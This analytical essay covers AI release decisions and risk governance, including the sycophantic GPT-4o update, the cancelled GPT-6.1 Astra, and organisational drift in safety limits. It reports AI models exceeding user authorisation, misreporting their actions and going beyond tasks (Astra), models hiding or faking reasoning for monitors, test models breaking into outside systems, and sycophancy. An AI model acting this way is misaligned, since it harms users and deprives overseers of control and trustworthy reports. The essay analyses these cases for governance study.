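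The problem began in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model according to ratings of its answers. For this update, OpenAI added a new rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main rating's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update then went through several checks. The results of automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the company used its tests for deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to block launches. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who talked to it felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and the launch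 process had no test for it.

OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' impressions. It finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the old version. It later described the launch as "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the testers who had tried the model.

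The user trial was particularly weak evidence because it measured something close to what the training had rewarded. Thumbs-up clicks counted in both the trial and the new rating. If people tend to like flattery, a sycophantic update may do better than a sound update in such a trial.

A company can have a favourable user trial and still have good reason to worry about an update. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 update in 10 is seriously sycophantic, and that 80 per cent of sycophantic updates and 60 per cent of sound ones do well with users. A good trial then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic slightly, from 10 to 13 per cent. Suppose also that testers feel uneasy about half of the sycophantic updates and a tenth of the sound ones. If their unease is otherwise independent of the trial result, a good trial and uneasy testers together put the chance at about 43 per cent.

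OpenAI's decision to launch the update was less careless than it now looks. Testers can dislike a change in tone for many reasons, and a company that cancelled an update whenever one of them felt uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch, and a few days might have been enough to find out what was bothering the testers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault that lasted a few days could reach many people.

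OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could measure them only indirectly and the user trials looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
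- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Of these, the promise to block launches over model behaviour matters most. OpenAI had been weighing testers' impressions against users' approval, and it now promised to make good behaviour a requirement for release. This gives testers more influence but not a veto, because someone above them still decides when their unease is serious enough to block a launch.

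### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI settled a similar conflict the other way in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. On 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

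Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model would go beyond its task without checking back for further directions.

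An agent that oversteps its authority does more damage if it also conceals this. If it deletes customer records without permission but admits it at once, the damage is limited because the user can restore a backup. Suppose an agent oversteps its authority in 2 per cent of tasks and conceals this a quarter of the time, leaving hidden damage in 0.5 per cent of tasks. If both rates doubled, hidden damage would occur in 2 per cent of tasks, four times as many. A weighted sum that scored the two faults separately would not reflect this combined effect.

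| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence or reasons for release | Good automated tests and favourable user trials | An expected improvement in working without human help |
| Evidence against release | Some testers' impressions | Worse results than the previous model in two evaluations |
| Decision | Release, then withdraw within days | Cancel before release |
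| Who explained it | OpenAI, in an unsigned account of what "we decided" | Jain, by name |

Jain's explanation doesn't show that she made the decision, which under the Preparedness Framework would belong to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated. Deception is not one of the dangers the framework tracks, but a model with High or Critical abilities needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour, and OpenAI can meet that requirement partly by showing that the model has very few signs of deception.

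The cancellation is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, but there are other explanations. The measurements were bad in 2026, whereas in 2025 they had favoured release and only impressions had counted against it. We therefore can't tell from the cancellation whether OpenAI would now block a model that scored well but made its testers uneasy. OpenAI also gave up less than it would have by abandoning a whole generation of models, since GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks and OpenAI could go on selling it. After the Hugging Face breach, another incident with an agent that exceeded its instructions would have been especially damaging. In the acceptance rule, *V* was probably smaller and the expected harm larger than for a first release, so OpenAI could have made this decision without any change in its willingness to bear risk.

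Independent researchers mostly approved of the halt. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is fair to the fault but less fair to the evidence, because engineers can estimate how often a brake will fail, whereas Baronchelli acknowledged that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

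Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may leave the cause untouched. A company that responded to GPT-6.1 Astra's results that way could produce a model that met the minimum but was just as untrustworthy in new situations.

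### How much influence safety staff have

Outsiders can rarely see how much weight a company gives its safety staff, and research on responsible-AI workers suggests that formal policies can exaggerate it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and their concerns were harder to quantify than their colleagues' goals, which came with metrics. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. People who raised ethical problems often did so at considerable personal risk.

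An earlier set of interviews, *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), found similar obstacles, including badly aligned incentives and organisations that acted only under outside pressure. Both studies asked the people doing the work, who may overrate the importance of their own concerns, and neither concentrated on catastrophic risk at frontier developers. But the difficulty with numbers closely resembles the GPT-4o case, in which testers had an impression to set against the data of people who favoured launching.

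Frontier developers have given staff some protection. At OpenAI, any employee can report a possible breach of the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. At least one of the available recipients is an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one must be a Board member. Anthropic promises to protect people against retaliation for reporting problems, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

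Anthropic also gives at least 200 employees the full risk report. This may be a stronger check than the complaints procedure, because people can object to a decision only if they know what it was based on. It also makes it harder for a manager to play down a bad result, since any of those employees could notice and speak up.

These channels work best for reporting broken rules. An employee who thinks a release complies with the policy but is still reckless has no violation to report. That person can try to persuade the decision-makers, resign, or speak publicly. Resigning is most effective for people who are hard to replace, but it also removes a cautious person from the next decision.

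### Employees who think a model should never come out

By November 2026 some employees' objections went beyond individual launches. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. These sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit first.

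Two dozen sources are enough to establish that the disagreement is real, but not how common it is. Worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and the article gives no figure for the share of staff who agree with them. But staff risk their jobs by speaking, so some who share the worry will have kept quiet.

Some managers share researchers' concerns about the pace of AI development. Anthropic's alignment lead posted in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, and the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for limits on its speed. Much of the disagreement is about what a company should do alone while its competitors continue. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might hold back even if that harmed its own interests, and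 noted that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them, which could undermine all the release procedures. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra because it did badly on honesty tests, but a more skilful deceiver might do well on them. A fixed minimum score would then let through the worst models along with the best, and a second signature would not help if both people were looking at the same misleading results.

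One proposal under discussion inside the companies is to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but a company would still have a reason to run a model that speeds up its own research. It would also still be exposed to accidents. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems had never been on sale.

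A procedure that starts with a planned launch could miss a model used only inside the company. OpenAI's framework covers internal agents if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed. The company can use the model during that time.

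OpenAI has proposed moving the decision earlier still. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes this as a goal and admits that AI developers will struggle to match those industries' rigour. An earlier checkpoint has a practical advantage, because a company that stops a run halfway has spent less money and made fewer promises to customers than one that cancels a finished product.

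### Whether the company should decide at all

All these arrangements leave the final decision with the company that stands to profit. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the cancellation but argues that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. If OpenAI was free to cancel the model, it was also free to release it, and people outside the company would have had no say either way.

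The usual argument for letting developers decide is that they know the most about their models and can act fastest. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, and a regulator would probably have taken longer. But speed helps most with faults that a company can reverse. If a model could cause a catastrophe, it may be worth waiting for a decision from someone with no stake in the launch, provided that person can see the same evidence as the company.

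In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment and its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include conversations with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a process for resolving disputes. Assessors who can talk to staff might hear about the kind of unease that never reached a test report in the GPT-4o case. The arrangements address Barez's complaint about secrecy better than Jackson's, since the assessors still can't refuse a launch.

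## How companies that use AI set their limits

A company that buys access to a model can decide what to use it for, how closely someone checks the output, and how many mistakes to accept, but not whether the developer releases it. The company is responsible for fewer uses than the developer is, and it usually understands those uses much better.

A company that uses AI knows far less about the model than the developer does. NIST warns that a developer may not disclose how it measured risk, and that its measures may not match the deployer's. A vendor might measure a 2 per cent error rate on tidy test questions, while a hospital's notes are full of abbreviations and typing mistakes. The hospital can run its own test, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If it checked 500 of its own cases and found 10 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 3.6 per cent. The hospital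 also has to test again if the developer changes the model.

### From a list of uses to a written limit

NIST publishes a Playbook of suggested actions to go with its AI Risk Management Framework. *Govern*, the chapter on policies and responsibilities, recommends that a company keep an inventory of its AI systems, preferably all of them, and make a particular person or team responsible for it. The company's policies should also cover systems bought from others, which are easy to overlook because an AI assistant can arrive in a routine update to software the company already uses.

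The company then sorts its uses of AI by how much harm they could do. NIST suggests placing each use's exposure (likelihood times impact) on a scale such as red, amber and green. This is quick but can mislead, because if a company scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, a trivial mistake that happens every day gets the same score (5 × 1) as a fatal one that almost never happens (1 × 5).

Bank supervisors put more weight on consequences. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework for its examiners on 4 November. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by what could go wrong, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, regardless of how technically advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

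NIST advises companies to set a maximum risk for each setting where they use AI, and not to deploy a system, or to withdraw it early, if it exceeds that limit (Playbook, chapter on mapping risks, reproduced on myctrl.tools). One company may therefore need several limits for the same model. Each limit also needs a unit, such as wrong doses per 1,000 prescriptions, or nobody can tell when the system has passed it.

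Someone has to approve each use of AI. Developers have committees and boards for this, but a company that uses AI may need only a named manager with the authority to refuse. The AI Forum NZ guide *Align with Organisational Risk Appetite* suggests that a simple set of rules may be enough for low-risk uses, while riskier ones may need clear thresholds and a way to refer decisions to senior staff.

The approver should also record the trade-off. NIST's *Manage*, the chapter on responding to risks, advises companies to weigh a system's risks against its benefits, consider doing the job without AI, and write down which risks they have accepted or passed to somebody else. Without that record, a later manager can't tell whether the company accepted a risk or never noticed it.

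Finally, the company should revisit its limits as it learns from monitoring and incidents. It should also look for what NIST calls "off-label" uses. If a hospital approved an assistant for writing letters but nurses now ask it about doses, the original approval did not account for that risk.

### One assistant, three decisions

Suppose a hospital, a bank and a small software firm are all considering the same AI assistant, which makes a mistake in 2 per cent of tasks. For each of them, the expected harm per task is

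error rate × share of errors that people miss × average harm of a missed error

The hospital wants the assistant to draft the list of medicines patients take home. The bank wants it to write letters explaining loan refusals to applicants. The software firm wants it to help with routine code. All figures except the error rate are invented for illustration.

| | Hospital | Bank | Software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
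| Errors that people catch | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| Missed errors per 1,000 tasks | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Average harm of a missed error | $20,000 | $500 | $200 |
| Expected harm per task | $80 | $4 | $0.20 |
| Staff time saved per task | $50 | $10 | $5 |
| Decision | Use it with a second check | Keep it out of refusal letters | Use it for routine code |

The software firm has the easiest decision because automated tests catch most bad code before customers see it, and the firm can undo the rest. It might still forbid the assistant from changing payment code, where a missed error would cost far more than $200.

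The hospital would lose more than it gained if a busy doctor were the only check. But if a pharmacist reviewed each list for $10 and caught 90 per cent of the errors the doctor missed, the expected harm would fall to $8 per list. The total cost would then be $18, against a saving of $50.

The hospital also needs to know how often doctors make mistakes without the assistant. NIST points out that judging a system meant to assist or replace people requires a human baseline, which is hard to establish. If unaided doctors leave 3 errors per 1,000 lists, the expected harm is already $60, and the assistant without a pharmacist adds only $20. The hospital could argue that this justifies skipping the pharmacist's check, but it would get the saved time while patients would suffer much of the added harm. With the pharmacist, missed errors fall to 0.4 per 1,000, so patients are safer than they were before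 the hospital bought the assistant.

The bank would save $10 a letter for $4 of expected harm, but if it sends 100,000 refusal letters a year, 800 of them will contain a mistake that nobody caught. US law entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons, and saving money on the letters doesn't excuse a bank for giving a false reason. The bank could still use the assistant to summarise documents that a loan officer reads anyway.

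All three could be equally willing to accept risk. The differences in this example come from the harm a mistake can do, the chance that someone catches it, and a law that applies to one of the uses.

The chance of catching a mistake is the least certain of these figures, because a reviewer who sees 98 correct answers in every 100 may stop looking carefully. If the hospital's doctors caught only half the errors, the pharmacist would still keep missed errors to 1 per 1,000. If the pharmacist also caught only half, the rate would rise to 5 per 1,000, which is worse than doctors working alone.

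The hospital might set its maximum at 1 missed error per 1,000 lists and audit a sample to check. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below the limit, it would have to examine about 3,000 lists and find no missed errors. A large hospital could do that in a few months. A clinic that discharges 50 patients a week would need more than a year, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Smaller organisations may have to rely on limits they can check directly, such as a rule that the assistant never handles certain drugs.

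### What bank supervisors expect

Banks used statistical models to judge borrowers long before chatbots existed, so their supervisors have more experience than most with the risks of relying on a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It notes that a similar model can carry different risks at two banks, and recommends more rigorous oversight for models that matter more. How much a model matters depends on how heavily the bank's decisions rely on it and what the bank uses it for. A model that sets the price of every mortgage deserves closer attention than one that forecasts demand for cash at a single branch.

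The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get it changed. A bank should normally validate a model before using it, even if it comes from a vendor who keeps the code secret. If the need is urgent, the bank can use the model first, but should then consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

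However, the guidance doesn't cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agents, which act on a user's behalf. The agencies considered both too new and fast-changing. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* pointed out that this left bankers to work out their own limits for agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin on the same guidance, said that the agency and the other supervisors planned to ask for information about how banks use these systems.

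In November, the OCC issued a framework for banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the factors a bank might consider, including whether it can reverse a decision, how a mistake would affect customers and how sensitive the data are. The framework distinguishes between having a person approve each action beforehand and having a person monitor the system who can step in.

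The volume of work often determines whether it is practical for people to approve each of an AI agent's actions or only to supervise it. Suppose a bank's agent proposes 10,000 payments a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. The bank would need more than 40 full-time reviewers to approve them all. It might instead let the agent make small payments under supervision and require approval for large ones, especially if it couldn't get the money back.

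Neither the April guidance nor the OCC's framework is binding, and neither gives banks a maximum error rate. The guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank won't be criticised just for departing from it, but supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's framework tells examiners that banks don't have to define a separate appetite for AI risk, because AI adds to risks they already manage, such as fraud and bad loans. That is sensible where a bank already has firm limits on those risks, since it makes little difference to customers whether a person or a model let a fraud through.

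*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that bank supervisors had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state banking agencies published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, so even small banks may have to explain how they decided that a use of AI was acceptable.

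### A line drawn in health care

US health law includes a limit that depends on human checking. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that makes recommendations to doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A hospital that buys exempt software can't assume that a regulator has tested it. The exemption depends on whether a doctor can check the recommendation, but a doctor with four minutes per patient may not check it. The hospital has to find out how many mistakes its staff catch in practice.

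### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance changes how much of the harm a deployer expects to bear, which is *s* in the acceptance rule. Suppose an AI assistant would save an online shop $60,000 a year, but its mistakes would lead to $100,000 in claims. If the shop's existing insurance paid 90 per cent of those claims, the shop would expect to pay $10,000 and would use the assistant. If the insurer excluded AI, the shop would expect to pay the full $100,000 and would not use it.

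Until recently, many companies had insurance cover for AI risks by default, because ordinary policies didn't mention AI. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers had never priced the risk, so they may have been unintentionally subsidising some uses of AI.

The law firm Fenwick notes that insurers now state explicitly how their policies treat AI, more often by excluding it than by promising to cover it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three of these and a broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley.

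| Exclusion | Insurance it applies to | AI-related losses it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' liability, professional errors and fiduciary liability | Losses from almost any use or development of AI, including a failure to spot AI content from someone else |

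Insurers are worried partly because one fault can affect many customers at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

The same problem can spread across companies. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million claim, and charges each firm $20,000 a year. It collects $20 million a year and pays out $10 million on average. If the firms' accidents are independent, claims will exceed premiums less than once in 500 years. If all the firms use the same model and a fault in it causes all their accidents at once, the average payout is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $1 billion.

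AI exclusions in insurance policies may be hard to apply. The standard wording removes cover for losses "arising out of" generative AI, but companies now use AI in so much of their work that the cause of an accident may be unclear. If an employee drafts a safety manual with a chatbot, edits it heavily and leaves out a warning, a court might have to decide whether the resulting injury arose out of AI. Nick Studer of the insurance broker Marsh said that where AI only changes an existing risk, it would be impossible to separate it from the other causes (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has a commercial interest in broad cover because it sells insurance to companies, but its argument about causes seems right.

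In July, it was still unclear how many insurers would adopt the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected rapid adoption, though some insurers might charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. Marsh's chief executive said in October that there had been very few claims so far. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that other policies may still pay for some losses, with cyber or property insurance covering business lost after an AI failure and directors' liability insurance covering claims that a company overstated what its AI could do.

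A company that deploys AI should read its insurance policies before it sets its risk limits. NIST also advises companies to review their insurance and contracts. A hospital, for example, would need to check its malpractice cover separately from its general liability policy.

### Whether written limits change decisions

Sceptics regard written risk tolerances as paperwork for examiners and insurers. NIST partly supports this view, conceding that its framework alone won't give an organisation the right incentives or culture. Technology workers in the interview studies described earlier also found that formal ethics policies had less influence than launch schedules. A bank that knows its supervisor can't enforce the guidance has less reason to treat its own written tolerances as binding.

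Researchers would learn more by asking whether a company has refused or withdrawn a use of AI because of its limit, and who made that decision, than by counting companies with a written AI risk tolerance. The count could include a company that copied a template and never looked at it again. It could also leave out a bank that controls AI through strict limits on fraud and bad loans and has no separate tolerance for AI, as the OCC allows.

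Companies still have a good reason to write the limit down before the results arrive. Suppose the hospital's audit finds 2 missed errors per 1,000 lists. A manager who likes the assistant can say that this sounds small if there is no limit. If the limit is 1 per 1,000, the manager has to stop using the assistant or ask someone to sign a decision to raise the limit. OpenAI's 2025 promise about deception may have worked this way for GPT-6.1 Astra, but a developer under public scrutiny may keep its promises more carefully than a hospital whose limits nobody outside has seen.

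Assessing an AI assistant properly costs small organisations more per user. If the assessment costs $20,000, a bank with 5,000 users pays $4 per user, while a software firm with ten users pays $2,000. The firm may sensibly skip most of the procedure. NIST suggests that organisations without a full governance programme can use an incident response plan to deal with failures and misuse. The software firm's plan could be a single page listing the forbidden uses, who can switch the assistant off, and how to undo its last changes.

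## How a company's limits loosen and tighten over time

The limits a company follows in practice can change while its written ones stay the same. A hospital that allows 1 missed error per 1,000 medicine lists might skip an audit in a busy month and another in the spring, and end the year with an error rate that nobody approved. Researchers have studied this drift in factories, ships and spacecraft for decades. Two of their accounts lead to different predictions about AI developers, and OpenAI's record since 2023 is a rough test of both.

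### Drift towards an edge nobody can see

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures everyday work as moving within a space with three boundaries: one past which the company goes out of business, one past which staff have more work than they can manage, and one past which the work is no longer safe. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff find easier ways to do things to stay away from the second. Both pressures push the work towards the third. People also keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and the pressures turn this motion into a steady drift.

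People feel the first two boundaries every day, in budgets and long hours, but they may discover the third only by crossing it. Overlapping safeguards also hide it, because a company can weaken one and see no effect. Suppose a plant makes ten dangerous errors a year and has four independent safeguards, each of which stops 90 per cent of them. One error in 10,000 gets past all four, causing an accident about once in 1,000 years. If one team lets its safeguard slip to 50 per cent, the average interval between accidents falls to 200 years, and the team will probably never notice. If two other teams do the same, the interval falls to eight years.

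Rasmussen found a similar pattern behind the 1987 capsizing of a ferry off Zeebrugge. People responsible for cargo, timetables and crews had each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see how their choices combined. Rasmussen argues that preventing the final mistake in such a case would probably only delay the accident until something else set it off.

For an AI developer, the theory predicts that limits will loosen first where nobody would notice, such as in the monitoring of minor training runs or the computing power reserved for long-term safety research. This can happen without any manager becoming more willing to take risks. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation, which suggests that the theory is coherent but is not evidence about any real company.

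### When a warning sign becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015; first published 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how people can come to accept a danger they see repeatedly. Challenger was a US space shuttle whose booster rockets had joints sealed by rubber O-rings. On several flights, hot gas eroded the seals. Engineers studied the damage, thought they understood it and applied fixes, and the shuttle kept returning safely. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". Because a second ring had always held, NASA waived its own requirements for the seals and kept flying without redesigning the joint.

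On 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's boosters argued against launching the next morning because of the cold. NASA had once expected engineers to show that a flight was safe, but by then it expected them to show that it was unsafe. The engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

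Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. It can happen without anyone choosing money over lives. The managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, but they read too much into past success. The shuttle had flown 24 times before that launch, but a shuttle with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on every flight would survive 24 flights in a row more than a third of the time.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after it had come to treat damage from falling foam as routine. Vaughan's chapter *System Effects* explains that every mission had faults in many parts, so neither the foam nor the O-rings stood out as a danger signal until after the accidents.

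Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies. They predict that each release without a catastrophe will make the next one easier to approve, even though the next model is more capable, and that a company could complete every step of its safety process and still drift. Their historical cases all ended in disaster, so the cases can show how drift works but not how often it leads to an accident. A company that drifted and then corrected itself would rarely be investigated.

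Rasmussen's theory suggests checking where a developer's money, computing power and time go, while Vaughan's suggests checking what happens to a bad test result.

### The promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the four years.

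OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its 2023 computing supply amounted to less than a fifth of its future computing. Suppose it had 100 units of computing a year in 2023 and its supply doubled every year. The pledge would be 20 units a year, which is 20 per cent of the total in the first year and 2.5 per cent in the fourth. OpenAI also didn't specify in the announcement how much it would provide each year, so it could have provided very little at first and still planned to keep its word.

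Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips and that the team never came close to receiving 20 per cent.

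OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. Sam Altman, its chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do, and he and its president, Greg Brockman, published a longer defence of its approach to safety. In these replies, they did not say how much computing power the team had received. Fortune's sources may have sympathised with the team, but OpenAI could have answered them by publishing that figure.

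The reported refusals fit Rasmussen's theory fairly well. Products needed the chips immediately, whereas the team was studying models that didn't exist yet, so nothing visibly went wrong when its work waited. Vaughan's theory fits less well, because the reports don't describe a warning sign that OpenAI learned to ignore. A simpler explanation is that the leaders changed their minds. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with them about the company's priorities for quite some time, so they knew what they were refusing, whereas real drift would have been harder for them to notice.

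### Less time for testing

OpenAI also seems to have shortened its safety tests. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed GPT-4o's tests into one week before its launch that May, and that some staff felt pressed to finish in time. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine o3, a reasoning model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

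OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had sped up the work and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Its Preparedness Framework, updated four days after that report, similarly explains that because OpenAI can now release better models more often, it wants tests that can keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check them.

This is a reasonable defence when testers already know what to look for. A computer can ask a model 10,000 known questions overnight, but those tests may not help anyone notice a danger the questions don't cover, as OpenAI found with the sycophantic GPT-4o update that same month.

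If OpenAI tests several models quickly and no catastrophe follows, its staff will naturally come to think that quick tests are enough. They might be right, but Vaughan's theory predicts that they would think so either way, so the theory is hard to test before an accident. Barkett and colleagues note that several researchers who left frontier developers between 2024 and 2026 said that standards had eroded over releases in which nothing visibly went wrong. This is some evidence of drift, though people who resign over safety are more likely than those who stay to say that standards eroded.

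### Telling learning from drift

A company that loosens a rule may have learned that the rule was unnecessary, or it may be drifting. To tell which, Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at what happened before each change. A learning company's revisions should follow new information about safety, while drift should produce revisions that follow competitive events and make the rules steadily more permissive.

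OpenAI's changes to its framework seem to reflect both competition and learning. The first version, published in December 2023, allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and to develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. The 2025 version replaced those scores with a judgment on whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and added a clause about rivals with weaker safeguards. Both changes gave OpenAI more freedom, and the second is explicitly about competition. A third change in the 2025 version looks more like learning. OpenAI made AI self-improvement its own category because it had concluded that self-improvement posed a distinct and possibly irreversible danger.

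A single revision can't show why a company's limits loosen or tighten, and the answer depends on which changes a researcher counts. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause would be hard to classify, since the company cited both its competitors and what it had learned about testing.

### OpenAI's pause in 2026

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached outside systems. OpenAI then tightened its limits in stages.

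| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release |
| Early August | Staff told a security conference that OpenAI was deliberately slowing research to improve security |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls |
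| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over a safety concern. Smaller training runs and product work continued throughout. Anthropic did not follow. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. That may have been true, but Anthropic's models had also escaped during tests, so the claim needed evidence from after those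 incidents.

One of OpenAI's new procedures puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, reversing the mistake NASA made before the Challenger launch. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity by a model. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. By contrast, OpenAI had learned of the July breach only a week after it happened, as Fortune (2026) reported.

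The procedure could still weaken with use. If the first 50 alarms are all false, the people on duty will be tempted to dismiss the next one within five minutes. OpenAI could check for this by occasionally staging a real violation and recording how staff respond.

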